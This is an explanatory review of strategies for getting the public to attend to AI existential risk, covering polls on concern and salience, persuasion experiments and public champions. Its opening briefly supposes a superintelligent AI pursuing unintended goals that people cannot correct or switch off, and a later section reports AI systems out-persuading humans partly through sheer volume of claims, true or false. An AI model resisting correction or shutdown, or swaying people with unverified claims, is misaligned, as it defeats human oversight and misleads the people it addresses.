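# Getting the public to attend to existential risk from AI: persuasion strategies and their limits

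## What public attention means and where it stands

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main concern is superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Companies train modern AI systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and no one has a reliable way to ensure that a trained system pursues the goals its makers intended. If a superintelligent system pursued other goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent. In the same week, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet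 Institute dismissed such scenarios as a distraction from real issues. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post on the public reaction, reports both remarks.

A handful of companies and governments make the decisions that most directly affect the risk, so the case for involving the public has to be argued. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, draws on political science to argue that policymakers in democracies respond to what the public supports and demands, at least in the constituencies that matter to them. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues that a US government that made the matter its top priority would have little difficulty stopping the race to superintelligence. He reasons that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and that they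 need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a few factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He reads the polls as showing that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but says the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". His view of what a government could do is an advocate's judgement, and it leaves open how a government would come to make the issue its top priority.

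### Four levels of attention

"Public attention" covers four things that can change independently. Awareness is having heard of a risk, or naming it without a prompt. Concern is telling a pollster that the risk is worrying or likely. Salience is how high the issue ranks among those a person considers important. Mobilisation is acting on the concern, for example by signing a petition, writing to a lawmaker, protesting or changing a vote.

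Suppose a nurse has read about Hubinger's estimate. She tells a pollster that AI seems quite likely to destroy humanity, but that the price of groceries will decide her vote. She has never written to her representative. She has awareness and concern but lacks the other two, and her representative has no way of knowing that she worries about AI.

Awareness of AI has little room left to grow in the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) estimates that 97% of adults there are at least aware of AI, based on 30,698 usable responses collected from randomly drawn addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. That figure covers AI in general, so it may include people who know AI only from a homework helper and have never heard the argument that it could cause human extinction.

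### How the question arose

Warnings about runaway technology reached a wide readership around 2000. That year Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species, and that scientists should give up some lines of research. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paper that gave "existential risk" its standard meaning, and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. All three wrote more about the dangers than about how to get the public to act on them.

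That second problem came up on internet forums, where people who already accepted the danger argued over whether to enter politics at all. In *The mind-killer*, a 2009 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Paul Crowley observed that one could do very little about existential risk without changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people, all of which is politics. The forum's members tended to avoid politics because they had seen too many online arguments go stale, but Crowley wanted them to find a way to do it anyway.

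In the replies, Hal Finney, a computer scientist, thought that most interest in politics resembled interest in sport, and that very few people could cause political change. Another commenter answered that perhaps only a few hundred people worked seriously on existential risk, so one more careful person could make a large difference. But the precedents offered, such as Louis Pasteur's germ theory and the printing press, were cases where small groups changed the world without contesting elections. A sceptic listed alcohol prohibition, drug prohibition and banking rules as policies that had not made what they were meant to prevent less likely.

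A commenter in the thread pointed out that few people make decisions by adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, so those who want more effort spent on these risks must either find arguments that work without that premise or find ways forward that don't depend on persuading large numbers of people. That choice still divides advocates. Another participant who had tried persuasion reported that newcomers to AI risk raised misconceptions faster than anyone could sort them out, although slow conversations that took one sub-question at a time usually went better. In 2010 the dispute moved on to whether alarming public claims made researchers lose credibility.

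### Concern and salience in the polls

The forum members argued from historical examples and personal experience. Polls now measure public concern, at least in the United States, and most recent ones show majorities worried about human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. SmarterArticles reports two more polls. In one, by YouGov for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the other, by Public First for POLITICO, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of that. The magazine The Argument (2026) found that far fewer voters, 27%, called extinction from AI likely.

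Few Americans choose AI when they have to rank issues. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, in which Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words, has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in September 2026, against 30% for the government and poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a survey of closely fought congressional districts, 1% chose AI from a list. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) has AI at 1% as the biggest issue and 4% as first or second choice. The figure was much higher in an October survey by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, in which 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs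 and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

| Level | Pollster and dates | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 (via SmarterArticles) | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Concern | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
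| Concern | Public First for POLITICO, 13–15 September 2026 (via SmarterArticles) | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | Concern about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Salience | Navigator Research, 5–14 May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" | 1% |
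| Salience | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Top two issues | 6% |
| Salience | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | US voters | "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" | 1% (4% with second choices) |
| Salience | Gallup, September 2026 | US adults | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Salience | AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026 (via EconoTimes) | 1,119 US adults | Most important issues for their vote, with several answers possible | 35% |

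### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27% come from polls taken in the same country less than four months apart. Some of the gap may reflect a real change over the summer, or the difference between adults and registered voters, but the questions also differ greatly. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-fifty chance can reasonably be concerned about it without thinking it likely.

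The headline figure from Public First's poll depends heavily on which answers are counted. 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline's 63% adds all three, and leaving out "moderate" lowers it to 37%.

The opening words of a survey question can also affect the answers. YouGov has asked people "How concerned, if at all" they are about AI ending humanity. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought this phrasing probably biased the results, but called YouGov reputable and the fault common. The wording mentions concern before the respondent does, so the question measures how concerned people say they are when prompted and gives little evidence of whether they were already thinking about the risk.

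Respondents also distinguish between what frightens them and what they think is likely. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a philanthropically funded survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025. Asked whether they were more likely to be excited or concerned about future advances in AI, 69% said concerned and 19% said excited. Fake photographs and videos extremely concerned 51% of respondents, and AI taking control of nuclear weapons extremely concerned 32%. But people rated AI control of nuclear weapons and AI-made bioweapons among the less likely outcomes, while they expected to lose privacy and low-paid jobs. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew a similar distinction from the American results, saying that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

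Differences in question wording also make trends hard to spot. The figures of 53% in October 2025 and 63% in September 2026 come from different pollsters who asked different questions, so the ten-point difference does not establish a trend. SmarterArticles nonetheless treats the September news as having moved the numbers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide because it compares the company's own results over time. The share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a party gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

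A question about policy can hide that gap. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on this. But they differed on the speed of development, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought was too fast. Advocates can therefore cite the same month's polling as evidence of a bipartisan mandate, and opponents can cite it as evidence of a partisan panic.

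### What the ranking questions measure

Salience figures range from 1% to 35% for a simpler reason, which is that some polls let people pick several issues and others make them choose. In AP-NORC's October survey, 85% of adults counted the economy among their most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Those shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent picked more than three issues and could include AI without giving up another. Gallup, Navigator and Echelon made people choose between issues, as an election does, and AI ranked below almost all the others. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports an earlier survey that let people name several problems in their own words. Even there AI missed the top ten, in which the lowest-ranked issue, taxes, was mentioned by 13%.

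Even the small numbers overstate how many people rank extinction highly, because a voter who names AI may be thinking of jobs, schools or electricity bills. The construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, seems to concern more people. In an October Gallup survey cited by EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

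In The Argument's poll, which asked the same people both questions, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI as an important issue. So only about 2 of those 27 points, or roughly one in fourteen voters who expect extinction, also put AI in their top two issues. Among all voters, 6% did, or about one in seventeen. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but on these numbers, believing that AI will probably end the human race does little to move AI up a voter's list. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives.

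SmarterArticles finds this gap anomalous and expects sincere fear of extinction to produce mass petitions and a voting bloc. Climate change suggests otherwise. A participant in the forum thread recalled a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that Europe's green parties had seen no huge surge in support. People may often hold grim beliefs about distant or very large threats without reordering their lives, and if so the AI figures are ordinary. Few people have mobilised so far. About 300 joined a march in London on 28 February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest yet on AI safety.

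AI came 29th in a ranking of 39 issues that Gizmodo reported in spring 2026, but it had risen more in a year than any other issue. It was still not a leading issue in the November midterm elections. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

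### How researchers measure persuasion

A one-time poll cannot show whether a message changed anyone's mind. The strongest way to test this is a randomised experiment. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups, shows one a video about extinction and the other a video about gardening, and then asks everyone whether AI worries them. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second say yes, the estimated effect is six percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over four. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be similar in age, politics and prior opinion, so the video is the most likely explanation for the difference. The result may not hold for other videos, audiences or times. Many experiments also measure opinion within minutes, and only a follow-up weeks later can show whether the effect lasted.

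A before-and-after survey, in which the researcher questions a group, shows them the message and questions them again, is cheaper. Without a comparison group, though, the researcher can't separate the message's effect from the effects of other events in between. For example, a study run from 1 to 20 September 2026 would have coincided with an AI researcher's widely reported resignation, Hubinger's estimate, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive in favour of slowing down, and the press coverage of all three, as SmarterArticles chronicles. People dropping out between the two rounds can also skew the result, because those who stay may be the ones who liked the message.

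Both designs are vulnerable to demand effects, in which respondents guess what the study is for and give the answer that seems welcome. The before-and-after survey is highly vulnerable, because someone who answers a question about extinction, watches a film about it and then gets the same question again will almost certainly guess the purpose. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because only one group sees the material that gives the purpose away. To reduce these effects, researchers can hide the key question among unrelated ones, have a different organisation ask it some days later, or record an action that takes effort, such as sending a letter to a representative. Recording an action also lets them measure mobilisation as well as concern.

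Campaigners often use a third method, the dial test, in which people turn a dial or move a slider while a message plays. Stone's respondents rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages this way, on a scale from 0 to 100. The method is good for finding the sentence that loses an audience. But it doesn't show what people would have thought without the message, and a high score may fade quickly. Messages that offered hope without naming a responsible actor or a concrete plan did well while people were listening, but much worse once they had thought it over.

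## Appeals to reason: explaining the argument

The simplest way to get people to attend to existential risk would be to explain it. On this view, anyone who follows the reasoning will see how much is at stake and give the issue higher priority. A less direct approach is to teach people to reason better in general and let them reach the conclusion themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described an indirect way to persuade by reason in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a March 2009 essay. His example was religion, which he regards as a symptom of poor reasoning. He asked what a teacher could cover that never mentions religion, is true and useful in its own right, and would still lead students to give up their faith. He imagined a strict test that would survey the students five years later and compare them with a control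 group. He thought one undergraduate course with no prerequisites could introduce nearly all the necessary material.

The essay's strategy applies easily to AI, though the essay is not about AI. People who have learned to weigh evidence and multiply the size of a harm by its probability should notice a neglected danger without an advocate pointing it out.

### The expected-loss argument

The core of the argument is the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people who would die. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths, which is more than the roughly 60 million people who died in the Second World War. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, here a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. A policy that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%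 would save 8 million lives in expectation.

The expected number of deaths stays large even when people disagree widely about the probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while generalist forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). At today's population, those figures give 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths, and even the lower number exceeds the population of Australia.

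Including future people makes the total far larger. Bostrom has suggested, as a conservative estimate, that humanity could have at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives ahead of it. A 1% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or 100 trillion. Many people don't accept that a life which never begins is a loss in the same sense as a death, but the figure of 80 million doesn't depend on that premise.

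A careful listener may still object that the 1% is a guess, or that nothing a government could do would lower it. In that second case, a huge expected loss is no reason to spend money. They may also reject expected value as a rule for rare and extreme events, and philosophers have proposed several alternatives. More explanation might settle some of these disagreements about facts and principles. But the evidence suggests that most people don't get as far as these objections, because the size of the number makes little impression on them.

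### Why large numbers make little impression

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration. Researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average by only 10%.

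Psychologists call this scope neglect. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to pay based on how that picture makes them feel. Other researchers think that people pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer that amount whatever they are asked.

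The same thing happens with human lives. In a study of chlorinated drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, researchers raised the stated risk of death 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Results like this fit a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in deaths adds about the same amount of feeling. If that amount is one unit, a disaster that kills 1,000 people produces three units of feeling, and one that kills all 8 billion produces just under ten. The end of humanity would then feel about three times as bad as the smaller disaster, although it would kill eight million times as many people.

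A small brain study supports this picture. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026) scanned 25 people while they read headlines about lives or money at risk. Their brain responses grew with the amount of money but shrank as the number of threatened lives in their own country grew. For lives abroad, responses peaked at moderate numbers.

Telling a vivid story doesn't solve the problem. *Frozen by stress* (2019) summarises an experiment in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotionally rich way offered similar amounts to save one panda or four. Vividness makes an audience care, but also makes them less sensitive to numbers. An advocate who describes a superintelligence killing one family may get more attention than one who says "80 million", but will struggle to show why this risk deserves more attention than a risk to a single town.

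Yudkowsky's chapter covers two other obstacles that explanation alone would not remove. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction. Research suggests that people living on flood plains treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that can happen. People also look to one another before reacting. In one experiment, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but when three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Only 10% of participants reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it, even though they could see the smoke in every case. Similarly, a voter who finds the case for AI risk convincing may look at calm neighbours and colleagues and conclude that it can't be an emergency.

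Yudkowsky warns against using these findings to treat every unmoved listener as biased, which is tempting for advocates. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error to refute the opponent's factual errors first. A person may have good or bad reasons for thinking AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, but scope neglect doesn't explain that estimate.

Some listeners accept that the stakes are high and still put the issue off. For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers and other legal advocates working on existential risk, Bliss interviewed 53 people. One said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about existential risk with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Arguing that the expected loss is larger does not answer their objection, which is about which problem to deal with first.

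### How people judge extinction

The expected-loss argument treats extinction as very bad because of how many people would die. Many philosophers add that it would be uniquely bad, because humanity could recover from any smaller catastrophe. Derek Parfit, who made this argument in 1984, predicted that most people would disagree with him. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted respondents who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

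The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | What it changed | UK sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
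| Sterilisation | People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | A short text asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about the plain version. The zebra and sterilisation versions suggest that this is because human suffering draws people's attention away from the loss of the species, although in the US sample the effect of the sterilisation version was too small to rule out chance. The reminder is the most useful result for anyone who hopes to persuade by explaining. A few sentences, containing nothing that respondents could not have worked out themselves, doubled the share in both countries. In a blog post with the same title, Schubert (2019) concluded that lay views of how bad extinction is "may be relatively unstable", partly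 because most people have not thought much about the question.

People who change their view after reading one paragraph may change it back after reading the next. The reminder also gave respondents a hint about which answer the researchers had in mind, so politeness could explain some of the effect. The utopia version is weak evidence about persuasion, because respondents were judging a different future, and an advocate can't promise the public a world without war or sadness.

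The researchers put the same questions to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Advocates therefore start from a premise that about four in five members of the public don't apply unless someone raises it. In AI advocacy, this difference matters mainly when advocates ask the public to put extinction ahead of other disasters, because people already think extinction is terrible. In an earlier part of the research, 78% of Americans called it bad, and the average respondent felt strongly that it needed preventing.

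### Teaching people to calculate

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, came close to testing whether better reasoning produces more concern. They surveyed people between 2022 and 2024 about extinction from any cause.

The researchers first found that Americans don't think extinction is far-fetched. The median respondent put the chance of it this century at 5%, which at today's population is an expected loss of 400 million lives. The median respondent also said the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to become society's very highest priority. In another survey, people ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority when the researchers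 asked about extinction alone. The polls on AI show the same gap between concern and salience.

Coleman and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, with 1,000 people, half first said how likely a risk to a single city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. The comparison was meant to bring out how much larger extinction is, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues in almost the same way.

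The other experiment resembled a very short version of Yudkowsky's course. Half of 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, with practice problems such as whether to prepare for an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most learned the method (85% got at least two of three problems right). The researchers then told the trained group to apply it to the remaining questions. They gave extinction about the same priority as the untrained group did, −0.69 against −0.68 on a scale from −3 to +3. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was much lower, 5% against 12%.

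That result counts against the expectation that clearer thinking produces more alarm. The training may have led people to replace a gloomy impression with a more considered estimate, which was lower. Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. But reflective people differ from others in many ways, so the training experiment is better evidence about the effects of teaching. It is still a weak test of Yudkowsky's proposal, because participants spent a quarter of an hour online instead of taking a university course, and nobody checked on them five years later. For advocates, it shows more narrowly that people can learn the expected-loss calculation and carry it out correctly without changing their priorities.

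### An evening at Harvard

A full explanation of the case for AI risk, with time for questions, might do better than a lesson in arithmetic. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey before and after the event.

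Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move by whole ranges, and it moved by one. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

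People less familiar with the arguments were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values, but ten people are too few to support or rule out that explanation.

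Self-selection limits how far these results apply to other people. The attendees were willing to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. Dropout may also have inflated the rise, since forty people answered only the first survey.

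The lack of a control group is a separate problem. Only about an hour separated the surveys, so outside news probably didn't interfere. But a talk that argues for a high number is likely to make some people report higher estimates than they hold, even in an anonymous survey. Some people might also have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about the subject without a speaker. Giving the survey to a random half of the audience before the talk and to the other half afterwards would have removed the effect of repeating the question, but not the pressure to agree with the speaker. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only at the end, when people who had just learned a lot might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

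The event is therefore modest evidence that an hour of explanation raises interested newcomers' stated estimates. Kestin and Soares did not measure whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

### Four months of argument

Understanding an argument may not be enough to persuade people, even when they are well informed and debate it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They explained their forecasts to one another and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and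 colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months "neither side materially moved the other's views".

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both put the chance of its arrival by 2100 at around 90%, according to 80,000 Hours. Ordinary forecasting contests penalize mistakes, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so participants had little to lose by keeping their first view.

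The tournament is now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasts predate ChatGPT and almost everything that has since made AI part of daily life. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the institute's more focused follow-up, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Again, extensive discussion produced little convergence, but it did clarify the dispute. Even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over 1,000 years, so much of the disagreement was evidently about timing.

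In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reviews 38 short-term questions whose answers are now known. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous a person thought AI was, so neither side can cite its overall record as a reason for the other to change its mind.

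These studies show how hard it is to change the minds of people who already have considered opinions. They provide much less evidence about the general public, most of whom have never had to defend an estimate of the risk.

### Where information does change opinions

There is good evidence from topics other than extinction that information changes people's views on policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. The researchers randomly gave each worker either a human manager or an algorithm that assigned their tasks. Working for the algorithm affected people's performance and job satisfaction, but weeks later it had not changed their views on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary did change those views,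 and the change was still measurable days later.

Sceptics who read about greater accuracy and consistency became more favourable, and people who read about racial bias became less favourable, even when the information contradicted their earlier opinion. The university's summary does not include effect sizes, but the findings suggest that a short text can change people's views on AI policy. This could encourage the AI industry as much as safety campaigners, since commentary on benefits also changed opinions.

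*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of persuasion by conversation. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system, and rate it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. Randomly chosen members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI systems by about 13. Of the people who initially opposed the position and talked to an AI system, 48% ended up supporting it.

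Most of the advantage seems to come from the volume of information. An AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters given extra coaching. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than those who led with information.

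This supports explaining the argument, but suggests that advocates have been giving the wrong kind of explanation. The expected-loss argument is a single abstract claim, while the persuasive conversations contained dozens of specific ones. The evidence also weakens the idea that people were following the reasoning, because the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones. A well-informed campaigner for AI safety would have no reliable advantage over an opponent who made up claims at the same rate.

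The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level that chance could explain. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a separate experiment on charitable giving. AI persuaders raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither group of participants gave measurably more when offered another chance to donate.

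### Whom argument moves

Argument works best on people who are new to a question and have agreed to spend time on it. The Harvard newcomers had given up an evening, and Hackenburg's participants were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A LessWrong commenter similarly reported in 2009 that slow conversations about AI risk went better than quick ones. An appeal to reason therefore depends on already having some of the attention that advocates are trying to win. Effects measured under such conditions may not hold in daily life.

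Explanation also mostly changes beliefs. A good explanation may raise a newcomer's estimate of the danger, but when Coleman and colleagues lowered the threshold at which people said extinction should come first, those people did not change how they would spend limited resources. Explanation is probably better suited to the smaller number of people whose work gives them a reason to listen, such as officials, journalists and legislative staff, than to voters weighing AI against concerns such as rent.

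For a wider audience, reach may be a bigger constraint than the quality of the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. Because the effects fade within months, people would also need to hear the case repeatedly, from sources they already choose to listen to.

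## Champions: celebrities, scientists, insiders and online creators

Few people can check the case for AI risk themselves. Whether a superintelligent system would pursue the goals its makers intended is a technical question about machines nobody has built, so a bus driver or a member of Congress has little choice but to rely on someone else's judgement. This reliance is normal; most people believe that smoking causes cancer because doctors say so, without having read a study.

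Many advocates conclude that people judge a risk mainly by who takes it seriously, so they think the cause needs champions, well-known or trusted people who take it up in public. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people in a room filling with smoke rarely reacted when the others there stayed calm. Advocates hope that when a champion reacts to AI risk, others will too.

### What different champions offer

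A celebrity, such as an actor or a prince, may know nothing about AI but can bring the subject to people who would never have looked for it. That raises awareness even if it does nothing else.

A scientist offers expertise, so listeners who can't assess the argument can still reason that someone who spent decades building AI systems ought to know whether they are dangerous. This inference is weaker when experts disagree, because sceptics can cite experts too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in universities and companies saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

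Insiders can show that they are sincere by giving up money to speak out. Suppose a researcher will receive shares worth $500,000 if she stays at an AI company for two more months, but she resigns today to warn the public. Someone who privately thought the warning was nonsense would be unlikely to give up that much money, so her resignation is good evidence that she believes what she says, though she could still be wrong.

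Online creators are already familiar to their audiences. A teenager who has watched the same engineering channel since primary school may trust its presenter more than a professor she has never heard of. Creators also reach groups that AI researchers rarely meet. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora.

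### Famous warnings from 2014 to 2023

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a timeline of the first famous warnings about AI. In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article on the danger with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In October Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, then said that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

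These statements seem to have changed what people on Twitter associated with AI. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, analysed tweets from 2007 to 2018. They used the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that public fear depends on both the hazard and how people and the media pass on signals about it. Existential risk became a popular image of AI's dangers after the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had occurred, so they attributed the change to experts taking public positions.

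This is good evidence that prominent people can get others talking about a risk without an accident to cite. It is weaker evidence about the public, because Twitter users are not typical and a tweet that links AI with extinction may be meant to mock the idea. The timing also makes it hard to separate causes, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and Musk recommended it.

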